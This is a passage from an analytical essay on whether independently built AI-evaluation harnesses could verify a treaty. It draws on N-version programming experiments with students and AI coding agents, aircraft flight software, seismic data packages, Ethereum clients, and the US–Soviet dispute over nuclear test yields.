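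Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed, including all 11 written with OpenAI's Codex agent. The worst failed on 10,469 inputs. Two or more AI-written programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Ron and colleagues write that 24 of the student programs failed in the original experiment, but Knight and Leveson's table shows 21.

| Programs written by | Programs | Never failed | Inputs | Coincident failures | Expected if independent |
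|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US students, 1980s | 27 | 6 | 1,000,000 | 1,255 | 126 |
| Hong Kong students, 2002 | 34 | 30 | 100,000 | 57 | 63 |
| AI agents, 2026 | 48 | 27 | 1,000,000 | 429 | 115 |

The most common mistake was calculating the wrong circle. Some of the 15 conditions require the program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so it needs the smallest circle that contains them. For two of these conditions, many of the AI-written programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, a program with this mistake will wrongly report that the points don't fit.

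Ron and colleagues trace most of the failures to weaknesses in the specification, but this one looks more like a geometry mistake. A condition on angles is a better example of an unclear specification. Some programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro measured the angle on the other side of the corner, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. Four students had the same kind of trouble with cosines forty years earlier.

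The 21 faulty programs form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. That number is possible only if 16 programs failed on one set of inputs and two others on a different set, which gives 120 + 1 identical pairs. The other published counts are consistent with each other if two more programs, including the worst, also failed on every input in the larger set. In that case, 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, two failed on another ten inputs, and no other failures coincided. A single mistake, presumably the one about circles, would then account for almost all the coincident failures, in all three languages and across several agents.

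Programs that failed on the same input may have given different wrong answers. A program failed if any of its 241 results was wrong, so two programs could fail on the same input with errors in different results, and comparing their outputs would then reveal the problem. But each result is only yes or no, so two programs that get the same result wrong will agree on it, and comparing them won't reveal that error.

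### How much voting helped

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and counted a group as failing whenever at least two of its members failed. Single programs failed 387 times on average, groups failed 131 times on average, and 11,844 groups never failed. They conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy.

The number of groups that never failed, 11,844, is weak evidence for this because 10,296 of them contain at least two flawless programs. In 2,925 of those, all three programs are flawless, so voting had nothing to correct. In the other 7,371, two flawless programs outvote a faulty one, whatever its mistakes were. Differences between faulty programs made the vote succeed in only 1,548 of the 7,000 groups with at least two faulty programs.

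Much of the fall in the average also came from the worst program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. Most of these failures occurred in that program alone, so any two other programs would outvote it. Without that program, the counts imply a fall from about 173 failures to 123, rather than a threefold fall.

On the 419 inputs that caused most of the problems, 18 of the 48 programs (37.5 percent) were wrong, and the majority was wrong in about 31 percent of the groups. Voting therefore did little against the most common mistake. Comparing programs is more promising, because if one program had the mistake, a second chosen at random would have lacked it 64 percent of the time, and a single disagreement can be enough for engineers to find and correct the mistake.

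Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied many small tasks instead of one. They had twelve models solve 224 programming contest problems in each of five languages. Some prompts only stated the problem, some asked the model to reason step by step, and some asked for an unconventional solution. Five attempts at each combination produced about 200,000 programs. The researchers discarded every program that failed any of three basic tests, then ran the rest on ten ordinary inputs and about 20 extreme ones per problem.

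Reliability here means the share of cases in which a program or group passes every test. The average program had a reliability of 0.88, and voting raised this to 0.90 with three programs and 0.91 with five. Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much voting would have raised reliability if the programs had failed independently. Groups of three achieved 43% of that gain and groups of five 44%.

The choice of models mattered most. Three programs from the same model achieved only 0.27 of the possible gain, compared with 0.44 for groups that included different models. Using different languages raised the figure from 0.37 to 0.44. Different instructions raised it only from 0.41 to 0.44, so asking a model to be unconventional did little to vary its mistakes. The best combination of two models reached a reliability of 0.97, but OpenAI's GPT-OSS, one of the two, reached 0.98 alone.

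Nogueira and colleagues then read about 650 of the faulty programs. In one task, the program had to check whether values on a grid were connected, and 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of them shared the same underlying flaw: they relied on totals such as grid size and ignored how the values were arranged. Two test tools with such a flaw would disagree often enough for someone to notice, but their developers might not realise that both were wrong for the same reason.

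### Why the two verdicts differ

Ron and colleagues recommend N-version programming with AI agents, while Nogueira and colleagues advise engineers to test the best single model before they pay for several versions. Their data differ less than their advice. Nogueira's measure, the share of the expected gain that voting achieves, can be applied to the missile programs. Of these programs, 56 percent were flawless, and 68 percent of the voting groups of three never failed. If failures had been independent, about 89 percent of the groups would never have failed. Voting therefore gained 12 of a possible 33 percentage points, or about 0.37 of the expected gain, slightly less than in the contest problems.

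The researchers reach different conclusions about voting because they use different comparisons. Ron and colleagues compare the average group with the average program, and by that standard voting also helped with the contest problems. Nogueira and colleagues compare the best group with the best single model. By that standard voting did not help with the missile program either, because a Codex program never failed and no group can do better than that.

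The right comparison for a treaty depends on whether the parties can tell in advance which tool is best. Ron and colleagues needed a million tests against a reference program to learn that the Codex programs were flawless. They could not have learned this from the 200-case entry test, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92 percent chance of passing it. States with no better test than that would be choosing almost at random from the 48, and a group of three would on average protect them better than one. States able to examine a single tool much more thoroughly might do better to put all their effort into that.

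### From small programs to a test harness

The students' missile programs were 327 to 1,004 lines long. Knight and Leveson warned that many faults in large systems arise where components connect, and that their results apply only to small pieces. The scoring code in an AI test harness, which checks whether a recorded answer is correct, is the part most like these programs. The experiments provide little evidence about how often two versions of agent software or model-serving software would fail together, because such software has to handle networks, time limits and a model whose output varies from one attempt to the next.

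Nogueira and colleagues argue that contest problems are a best case for independence, because each has a clear specification and one correct behaviour. If programs fail together even on these problems, the researchers expect no better from larger software with vaguer requirements. This is plausible for errors that come from misreading the specification, but a short problem may have only one or two natural solutions, whereas a large program gives programmers more decisions to make differently. Nogueira and colleagues also left out 342 problems that were too easy for the models and 824 that were too hard. Their 0.43 therefore describes tasks of middling difficulty, and nobody should expect the same number for a harness.

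All these researchers also compared each output with that of a reference program or with answers worked out beforehand. Treaty parties would lack such a check. No one has a reference score for how well a new model breaks into networks, so two states could only look for disagreements between their tools. Because the references followed the same specifications as the programs, the researchers could not count an error in the specification itself as a failure in any of the experiments.

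National teams might well use AI agents to write their harnesses, and the independence of those tools would then depend partly on which models the teams used. Two teams that relied on the same model could produce tools as similar as the same-model programs in Nogueira's study, even if the teams never spoke. Requiring different models would help, but not reliably. In Ron's experiment, 158 pairs of faulty programs were written by different agents, and in 87 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

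## Separately built software in everyday use

Aircraft makers and oil companies have faced the same choice with software that people depend on, unlike the programs in those experiments. Budgets, deadlines and regulators influenced what the companies did.

### Why Airbus and Boeing chose differently

In a *fly-by-wire* aircraft, computers turn the pilot's movements of the controls into electrical signals that move the panels on the wings and tail. Bishop explains that Airbus arranges its flight computers in pairs, and that the two computers in each pair run different software. One produces these signals and the other monitors it. If their results differ by more than a set margin, the pair shuts down and another pair with a different mix of software takes over.

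The two computers in an Airbus pair don't vote, so no one ever has to decide in flight which of them is right. This works because the aircraft carries spare pairs, but two states with one tool each would have no spare pair.

Canada's CANDU nuclear reactors use an even simpler arrangement, in which two different computer systems each control their own shutdown mechanism and nothing compares their results. Either system can shut down the reactor on its own. This suits a reactor because an unnecessary shutdown costs money but does little other harm. The same rule in a treaty would risk false accusations, which could do much more damage.

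Boeing began with separate versions of the flight-control software for the 777, which entered service in June 1995, but later abandoned them. The aircraft's three primary flight computers calculate how the control surfaces should move, and the majority wins if they disagree. The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995) reported that Boeing first had three teams at its supplier, GEC-Avionics, write the software. Pilgrim, an engineer at the supplier (later renamed), recalled in *Boeing 777* (2002) that the three languages were originally C, Ada and PL/M. In the end, one team wrote a single program in Ada. Palin, another of the supplier's engineers, explained that three different compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, prepare the program for three different processors. This protects the aircraft against a fault in one chip or one compiler, but any mistake in the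 Ada program is present in all three computers.

The engineers' accounts of why Boeing changed its mind differ. A source close to GEC-Avionics told the newspaper that the teams kept asking Boeing to clarify its specification, which slowed the work until Boeing settled on one program. But Gillon, who worked on the 777 from before its formal launch until it entered service, wrote in *Re: naval systems* (2002) that "certain decisions out of the FAA", the American aviation regulator, drove the change and that it came very late. He didn't say what those decisions were. Both accounts could be true. Boeing declined to be interviewed for the newspaper's article.

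Leveson (1987), in *The Sperry Plan, FAA Certification, and N-Version Programming*, reported that Boeing employees had rejected a plan to use several versions in place of structural testing, which runs each part of a program's code. If a regulator gives a manufacturer no credit for having three versions, the manufacturer must test each as thoroughly as it would test a single version. A treaty could create the same problem for host parties.

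Requests for clarification can also lead to shared errors. The coordinator of such a project sends every correction to all the teams, which removes ambiguities early but gives every team the same wrong answer if the coordinator misunderstands the problem. Bishop reports that teams in the NASA navigation experiment asked an average of 150 questions each, while teams in a later flight-control experiment asked only 11.

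Test flights of the 777 exposed a mistake that voting could not catch. On several early flights, the feedback signal indicated that the rudder had moved about 2 degrees further than the computers had commanded. The programmers had not anticipated how much the tail would flex, so the software treated the difference as a malfunction and shut off all rudder control. Engineers fixed this by widening the range of acceptable signals. Three separate teams might well have made the same mistake, since none of them could have observed the tail in flight before the test flights began.

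Boeing did keep a different kind of backup. The pilot can switch off all three primary flight computers and send commands directly to the electronics that move the control surfaces. If all electrical power fails, cables to the tail and some of the wing panels still let the pilot glide straight and level. Bishop thinks this kind of diversity may make more sense than extra versions of one program, because it can also protect against a mistake in the requirements.

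The later safety records of Airbus and Boeing can't show which choice was better, because their aircraft differ in far more than the number of programs, and no airline has flown a 777 with three written separately. When the 777 entered service, Mike DeWalt, the regulator's top software expert, told The Seattle Times, "To say the software is safe, I cannot tell you that." He could vouch only for the procedures Boeing had followed.

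### Nine packages and the same seismic data

Companies that look for oil and gas under the seabed send sound into the rock, record the echoes, and use software to turn the recordings into a picture of the rock layers. Because the companies compete, they developed this software in secret, but much of it follows the same published mathematics. Les Hatton and Andy Roberts realised that the industry had unintentionally carried out a large exercise in N-version programming.

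Their 1994 paper, whose abstract appears in *How Reliable is Scientific Software* (2021), compares nine of the 15 or so commercial packages that existed at the time. *The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) gives more detail. Each package had about 750,000 lines of code, of which the test used perhaps 150,000. A 46-page document fixed the order of the calculations and the value of every setting. Each package ran the data through 14 steps that used published algorithms, with each step working on the previous step's output, and the researchers compared the packages after each step.

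| Point in the processing | Typical difference between packages |
|---|---|
| After reading the data from tape | 0.001% |
| Fourth comparison point | About 8% |
| Sixth to tenth points | About 30 to 100% |
| After a later step that compresses the data | About 20% |
| Final point, where geologists study the picture | About 100% |

A difference of about 5 percent is visible to the eye on data of this kind. The packages' results agreed to six significant figures at the start but only one or two by the end, although geologists needed about three to place a well reliably. Experienced geologists from outside the study confirmed that the nine final pictures could lead to different conclusions about where the oil or gas was. Hatton put the cost of a misplaced well at 20 million dollars.

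Differences in computer arithmetic can't explain much of this disagreement. When an earlier study ran a single package on different machines with different compilers, the results agreed to four significant figures. Hatton attributes the rest to software faults, some of which were easy to see. Several packages shifted the data by one or two time steps, a classic sign of a programmer counting from the wrong number. The researchers removed these shifts before they calculated the differences, so the table understates the disagreement. Two packages contained subtle errors in the first step, which only read and reformatted the data.

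The researchers also took some of the discrepancies back to the companies. Each time, the developers found a fault, and correcting it removed the discrepancy. All the companies had quality systems and written testing policies, some of them exceptionally thorough. Yet Hatton later wrote in *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method* that some of the faults had stayed hidden for many years of running time. The researchers traced only part of the disagreement in this way, so the claim that faults caused nearly all of it is an inference, though a reasonable one.

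No package was clearly the most trustworthy. One performed poorly throughout, but among the others, the package furthest from the rest changed from step to step. The results also fell into clusters, so a majority could have shared the same error. Nobody could check the majority against the truth, because the rock was out of reach and drilling would have disturbed it. As the developers corrected faults, the packages' results moved closer together, but Hatton admits that no one could say what they were converging on. Two states comparing their scores for a new AI model would also have no known correct answer to check them against.

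The researchers could trace the faults because they compared results after each step. If they had compared only the final pictures, they would have known only that something was wrong somewhere in 150,000 lines of code. Looking only after the compression step might have misled them, because the difference fell to about 20 percent there before rising again. A test harness also compresses its data when it turns thousands of recorded actions into one percentage.

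Besides the 14 published algorithms, Hatton's test included 20 that each company had designed in its own way for the same purpose. The packages disagreed two to seven times as much on these as on the published ones. States that wrote their own specifications should expect a similar loss of comparability. Hatton also tracked a single package as its developers kept improving it. Its results agreed with its earlier ones to only one or two significant figures, hardly better than the agreement between rival packages. A single shared tool would therefore make scores from different years comparable only if the parties froze it, or reran the old tests whenever they changed it.

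### Several programs on one network

Ethereum, a public blockchain, is closer to a treaty in one respect, because separate organisations write programs that must all give the same result. Operators choose among several such programs, called clients, which follow a common specification and check whether each new block of transactions is valid.

In February 2025, Ethereum's developers tried an upgrade on Holesky, a network used only for testing. Three clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, were configured with the wrong address for the contract that receives deposits. Most of the network ran on these three, so the majority accepted an invalid block that two other clients, Erigon and Reth, correctly rejected. The network took about two weeks to recover. Separate teams had written the three clients, but this did not protect them against a wrong value in a configuration file. A test harness also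 has many such values, including the token limit and the number of trials.

Diversity worked better in January 2024, when a bug stopped Nethermind from processing a block on the main Ethereum network. Fewer than a tenth of the validators, the computers that vote on blocks, depended on Nethermind. They dropped out until their operators installed a corrected version, and the network carried on without them. The same bug in the most popular client would have been far more serious. The severity of both incidents depended on how much of the network the faulty clients controlled. Holesky had five clients to choose from, but this did not help when three of them dominated.

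Two incidents are too few to show how often separate clients help, and there is no single-client version of Ethereum for comparison. Developers also have little reason to publicise disagreements between clients that they fix before release, so successes are harder to count than failures.

### Three ordinary versions or one good one

In *N-version Design vs. One Good Version* (1997), Hatton argued from the evidence that several versions of a program are more reliable than one good version and cost-effective in the long run, especially where failure is expensive. He accepted that programs written by separate teams do not fail independently.

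In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) explain Hatton's reasoning. Suppose that a vote among three ordinary programs fails *r* times less often than one ordinary program, and that a state-of-the-art program fails *k* times less often than an ordinary one. Coincident failures reduce *r*, but the three ordinary programs are still the better choice if *r* is larger than *k*. Hatton judged that it was. He also assumed that *r* would grow as programs improved, so the case for several versions would be strongest where the reliability target was highest.

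Both ratios are hard to estimate. In the Knight–Leveson experiment, *r* was about 19. For *k*, Hatton's later paper gives 1 to 10 defects per thousand lines for typical released software and about 0.1 for some very good systems. These figures don't give *k* directly, because failures are not proportional to defects. The same paper cites a study of IBM products in which about a third of the faults took more than 5,000 years of running time to cause their first failure. If failures were proportional to defects, *k* would be somewhere between 10 and 100, and an *r* of 19 could be above or below it.

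Littlewood and colleagues tested the assumption that *r* grows. They removed the worst of the 27 missile programs one at a time, to imitate a better development process, and recalculated *r* for the remaining programs. It fell from 19 to 7 after four removals, then rose unevenly to 92 after fifteen. The rise gives Hatton only weak support, because the published rates imply that the figure of 92 depends on just four coincident failures in a million tests, and a few more or fewer would have changed it greatly.

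The NASA navigation programs gave the opposite result. The experimenters tested them under six conditions with different simulated sensor failures, and some conditions were much harder than others.

| Failures of one program, per million inputs | Failures of a vote among three | Ratio *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 18 | 2.1 |
| 73 | 17 | 4.3 |
| 83 | 17 | 4.9 |
| 472 | 140 | 3.4 |
| 6,387 | 100 | 64 |
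| 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 |

In the four conditions where single programs were already fairly reliable, voting reduced failures only two- to fivefold. It helped most where the programs were poor. This evidence is indirect, because the conditions varied in difficulty while the programs stayed the same, and Littlewood and colleagues concede that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. In their preliminary models, *r* could rise or fall. They concluded that nobody can rely on Hatton's claim as a general rule, since a developer would have to predict how the dependence between the versions would change as the versions improved.

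*N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) summarises an article by the computer scientist Lui Sha, who asked whether a team with a fixed amount of time and money should build one program or three that vote. He almost always preferred one, even if the three programs' failures were uncorrelated.

The disagreement is largely about how much worse a program gets when its developers have a third of the budget. Suppose the full budget buys a program that fails on 10 inputs in a million, and a third of the budget buys one that fails on 50. If *r* is 19, as in the missile experiment, three of the cheaper programs would together fail on about 2.6 inputs in a million, fewer than the full-budget program. If *r* is 3.4, as in the fourth row of the table, they would fail on about 15, more than the full-budget program.

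Bishop considers the chance that a program has no faults at all. If each program has a 90 percent chance of being faultless, at least two out of three will be faultless 97.2 percent of the time. To match that, the developers of a single program would have to use the extra money to cut its chance of containing a fault from 10 percent to 2.8 percent. If each program has only a 50 percent chance of being faultless, three are no better than one. These figures assume that a fault in one program does not make faults in the others more likely, which would be false if the specification contained a mistake. But they also leave out a benefit of voting, which can still give the right result when two faulty programs fail on different inputs.

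*Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to create, and that people have started to experiment with writing many versions of a program from one specification. If a second harness costs little to write, Sha's objection is somewhat weaker. For a treaty, though, inspecting the code may cost more than writing it, and cheaper programming does not make foreign code more trustworthy.

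Extra versions can also be worth the expense before anyone relies on them, because engineers can compare their outputs to find faults. Bishop describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program to protect a nuclear reactor. When the teams compared the programs, all the faults they found came from gaps and ambiguities in the requirements. Five of these faults were in only one version, and the other two were each shared by two versions. On inputs affected by a shared fault, a majority vote could have produced the wrong answer, but the third program's disagreement still revealed the fault.

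A later project repeated the comparison with early versions of the same programs and found 31 of the 33 distinct faults. In two other experiments, comparison found only 18 of 27 faults and 123 of 270, though it did as well as the alternative methods. Bishop suggests that differences in procedure explain part of the gap. In the reactor project, the engineers examined all three programs after any disagreement, whereas the other experimenters counted a fault as found only if a majority outvoted the faulty program. The reactor project also retested the programs after each repair, which exposed faults that earlier ones had hidden. It also found a fault shared by the finished programs, which everyone had considered perfect because they had all passed the same incorrect acceptance test.

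## Nuclear test limits checked with each side's own instruments

Unlike the people who compared those programs, governments that measure each other's weapons may not want the right answer, and each suspects the other. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit the size of their underground nuclear tests, but they had no common way to measure a test's size.

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow that July. It banned tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit had little to do with what anyone could measure. According to the Russian recollections in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), negotiators wrote the treaty in about three weeks and printed it with a blank for the limit. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993),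 the head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised the offer to 150 because the Defense Secretary would accept nothing lower.

Both governments announced that they would observe the limit from 1976, although the US Senate had not approved the treaty. However, they had promised to exchange technical data only on ratification, including the yields of two past tests in each geologically distinct testing area. The United States did not receive this data until June 1988, and until then it had to judge Soviet tests from seismic waves recorded outside the Soviet Union.

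### From ground motion to kilotons

An underground explosion sends out P waves, compression waves that travel through the body of the Earth and usually reach a recording station first. Seismologists take the logarithm of the wave's amplitude divided by its period, correct for distance, and average the results from many stations. This gives a magnitude, mb, which they convert into a yield *q* in kilotons with the formula

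mb = *A* + *B* log *q* + bias correction.

*A* and *B* come from past explosions of known yield. The American values came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the P waves' energy. The rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is cold and solid, so an explosion of the same yield produces a larger signal there. The bias correction is supposed to account for the difference.

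Suppose that the ground at a foreign site adds *b* to every magnitude and the seismologist doesn't correct for it. The true relationship is mb = *A* + *B* log *q* + *b*, but the seismologist solves mb = *A* + *B* log *q*′ for the estimated yield *q*′. Subtracting one equation from the other gives log *q*′ = log *q* + *b*/*B*, and therefore

*q*′ = *q* × 10^(*b*/*B*).

The US government kept its values of *A* and *B* secret. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) gives a formula for large Nevada explosions in which *B* is 0.8. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, an uncorrected bias of 0.4 in magnitude would, with that value of *B*, multiply the yield estimate by 10^0.5, or about 3.2.

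The United States had seen this happen on its own territory in 1965, when it set off an 80-kiloton explosion called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons, 3.75 times the actual figure, which implies a bias of about 0.46.

An AI test harness could be similarly biased against foreign models if its developers tuned the prompts and answer formats on their own country's models.

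### Half of the correction

When the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force office that runs the American monitoring network began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested in private, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the office's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a bias correction, but it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested. Evernden and Marsh put the recommended correction at 0.2 and the one suggested by the data at 0.40 or more.

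Van der Vink and Paine complain that the government never gave its reasons for the choice, which they describe as deliberately "conservative" and meant to avoid underestimating Soviet explosions. That aim is defensible for a state that mainly fears hidden violations. But if the true bias was 0.4, the correction still left every estimate 1.78 times too high. A legal test of 150 kilotons would appear as 267 kilotons, and any test above about 84 kilotons would look like a violation.

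The largest Soviet explosions at Semipalatinsk had magnitudes of about 5.8 just after the limit took effect and about 6.2 a few years later. The table applies Evernden and Marsh's formula to both magnitudes.

| Bias correction | Yield at magnitude 5.8 | Yield at magnitude 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 kilotons | 631 kilotons |
| 0.2 (adopted in 1977) | 112 kilotons | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 73 kilotons | 230 kilotons |
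| 0.45 | 55 kilotons | 173 kilotons |

On these figures, the partial correction would have put the early tests within the limit, but the later ones would have put the Soviet Union far over it again. Some American officials found the rise itself suspicious because they assumed that the Soviet Union had tested up to the limit from the start, so larger tests had to be illegal. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, offers other explanations, such as the possibility that the Soviet Union moved its largest tests from its Arctic site to Semipalatinsk.

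President Reagan told Congress in January 1984 that the Soviet Union was "likely to have violated" the limit (Reagan Library, 1984). He repeated the finding in the White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), but acknowledged that the pattern of testing was ambiguous and verification uncertain. He kept the finding in February 1987 in *National Security Decision Directive 260*, published by the U.S. State Department, although his government was still reviewing how it estimated yields.

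Reagan's own officials disagreed about whether a violation was probable. In *Presidential Report to the Congress*, Hafemeister recalls the 1987 review, in which he was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing. The State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not think a violation was probable, while the arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Secretary's office did. According to Hafemeister, the dispute was over the size of the bias correction, and Reagan broke the tie.

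The case for a violation was weak by then. If analysts used a correction below 0.35, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, but the same method put about as many American tests over it. If a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, random error alone will make about half of its tests appear to exceed the limit. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory that designed American nuclear weapons, analysed the whole distribution of Soviet yields and found it consistent with compliance. Their finding is especially credible because the laboratory had no obvious interest in clearing the Soviet Union.

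Critics of the official figures disagreed among themselves about the exact yields. With a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh still calculated an average of about 175 kilotons for the five largest Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk since 1978. They suspected small errors in the method and saw no military advantage in testing at 175 kilotons rather than 150. Columbia University seismologist Sykes and his colleagues used a smaller correction of 0.35 but different calculations, which included surface waves for some tests. They found an average of 149.7 kilotons for six large tests.

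### Why more measurements could make the error worse

American officials usually described their seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two. This meant that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Combining different kinds of seismic wave narrows the range. If *Z* methods have independent random errors and each has an uncertainty factor *K*, averaging their logarithms gives a combined factor

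*F* = e^(ln *K* / √*Z*).

The logarithm appears because the errors multiply or divide the yield instead of adding to it. The square root comes from averaging independent errors. If *K* is 2, two methods give an *F* of about 1.6 and three give about 1.5.

Averaging does not reduce a bias that the methods share. Suppose that the true yield is 150 kilotons, exactly the legal limit, and that a single method reads 1.78 times too high, typically giving an estimate of 267. With an uncertainty factor of 2, its stated range is 133 to 533 kilotons. That range includes the limit, so a careful analyst would hesitate to allege a violation. If three methods shared the bias, their average would still be 267, but the range would shrink to 179 to 398. Because that range lies entirely above the limit, the analyst would be more confident of a violation that had not happened. States that averaged the scores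 of several AI test tools with a common fault would run the same risk.

Rayleigh waves travel along the surface and largely avoid the hot rock under Nevada, so their magnitudes did not share the error in the P-wave magnitudes. This made comparing the two more useful than averaging them. When seismologists plotted P-wave magnitudes against surface-wave magnitudes for both countries' tests, the error showed up as a gap of about 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units between the two countries' points.

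An explosion can release stress already stored in the rock and distort the surface waves, and some analysts questioned the comparison for this reason. Evernden and Marsh answered with evidence that did not depend on surface waves. Soviet scientists had routinely published the travel times of P waves to a Soviet station at Semipalatinsk for earthquake research, and these times implied a bias of about 0.45.

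They also compared Soviet test yields with the warheads the Soviet Union was building. American intelligence estimated that several new Soviet missiles of the mid-1970s carried warheads of 300 to 600 kilotons. A correction of 0.2 put five large Arctic tests from before the limit took effect at 600 to 800 kilotons, which matched no known Soviet warhead. A correction of 0.35 put them at 400 to 500 kilotons. This evidence is weaker than the seismic evidence because it assumes that the Soviet Union tested the warheads at full power, but it supports the same conclusion.

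### A cable beside the bomb

The Reagan administration wanted to replace distant seismic measurement with CORRTEX, an American method used at the test site. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb's hole and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. Instruments on the surface record how fast the cable shortens, and analysts calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock. The administration expected CORRTEX to measure yields at Soviet sites to within a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar kinds of rock.

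Officials told Congress that CORRTEX was "direct", unlike seismic methods, and one claim was that it eliminated bias. Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, rejected both claims. Both methods detect a signal that has passed through rock, and both need a model of how the rock behaves. CORRTEX measures close to the explosion, so there is less rock to model, but small errors in distance matter more. For a yield near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance between cable and bomb changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

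CORRTEX yield estimates also depend on which interval of data analysts use. Piledriver, an American test in granite, had a known yield of 62 kilotons. Data from a 4.5-millisecond interval gave estimates from 45 to 175 kilotons, with an average of 110. A narrower interval gave an average of 60, but analysts needed experience of earlier tests in similar rock to know which interval to choose, so CORRTEX too depended on calibration.

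The Office of Technology Assessment proposed using CORRTEX to calibrate the seismic method instead of replacing it. Once both sides had measured the yields of a few Soviet explosions on site, seismologists could work out the bias directly. The office estimated that distant measurements would then also be accurate to within a factor of 1.3. Foreign teams would not have to attend every large test, and the seismic stations could also be used to look for secret tests. CORRTEX can't be used for that, because someone has to install its cable before the explosion.

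### The joint experiment of 1988

Specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats settle the dispute. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, they decided to compare their methods on real explosions, one in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk. Both sides would measure each explosion on site.

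The Nevada test was on 17 August 1988. According to a Washington Post report that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX measured a yield of about 155 to 163 kilotons. The two figures probably came from cables in two different holes. Under the headline "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'", the Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, which it described as the planned yield.

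The results are compatible. If the yield was 140 kilotons, a method accurate to within a factor of 1.3 should usually give a figure between 108 and 182. The American negotiator, Paul Robinson, insisted that the test was "clearly below" the limit. He may well have been right, since the United States had designed the bomb and could use its own measurements, including chemical analysis of the explosion's products, which is accurate to about 10 percent. A foreign inspector with only the CORRTEX readings could not have been sure that the test was below the limit. American officials had taken similar readings from Soviet tests as signs of cheating.

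The second explosion followed at Semipalatinsk in September, and American scientists measured its yield on site with CORRTEX. Analysts could now compare that measurement with the seismic signal from the same explosion, at the site where the bias was in question. A single test couldn't establish the accuracy of either method, but it let them directly check the size of the correction.

The Soviet Union also gave the United States the yields of five earlier tests, and in 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many others. Van der Vink and Paine compared four of these published yields with records from a station in Norway, and all four agreed to within a factor of 1.3. They wanted to include the joint experiment and the five earlier tests, but the American government refused to release those data, even though the Soviet Union had consented. The two governments could therefore check their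 methods in more detail than outside scientists could.

In 1990 the Bush administration dropped the charge of "likely" violations. Its report that year still said that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit, but it did not explain whether they had done so or the evidence was wrong. Hafemeister credits the on-site measurements with changing the official position, though he thinks the existing seismic evidence should have been enough to change it.

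### What changed in 1990

New verification protocols replaced the old arrangement, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) lists the new rules. They provided for seismic monitoring and CORRTEX-style on-site measurement of any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, on-site inspection above 35 kilotons, and an exchange of geological data about the test sites.

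The negotiators also had to define what counted as a single test. The protocol text at the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library treats two or more explosions as one test if they occur within a tenth of a second inside a circle two kilometres wide. An AI treaty would need a similar rule for repeated attempts at a task.

Each country still operated its own instruments and drew its own conclusions, unlike the members of the later comprehensive test ban, who share a data centre. But neither had to rely on the other's word for a test's yield or on a formula based on different geology. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test a month after the Senate vote, so there was little chance to see how the new rules would work in a crisis.

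### Measurement or policy

Van der Vink and Paine believe the dispute lasted so long because the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to keep testing. As long as officials could call the 150-kiloton limit unverifiable, they could put off talks on a complete ban. A former senior Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some people in the government saw CORRTEX's limitations as "virtues", because time spent on it delayed tighter restrictions. The White House had also rejected a proposal from members of Congress to put 12 seismic stations in the Soviet Union, while complaining that seismologists had no data from there.

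Officials also misdescribed the uncertainty. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. With an unbiased method accurate to within a factor of two, a 300-kiloton test has only a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less. Lamb adds that the chance of two such tests both measuring that low is 1 in 1,600. In June 1988 the director of the arms control agency treated a lack of proof of compliance as evidence of cheating. He said the government could not verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and continued, "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating".

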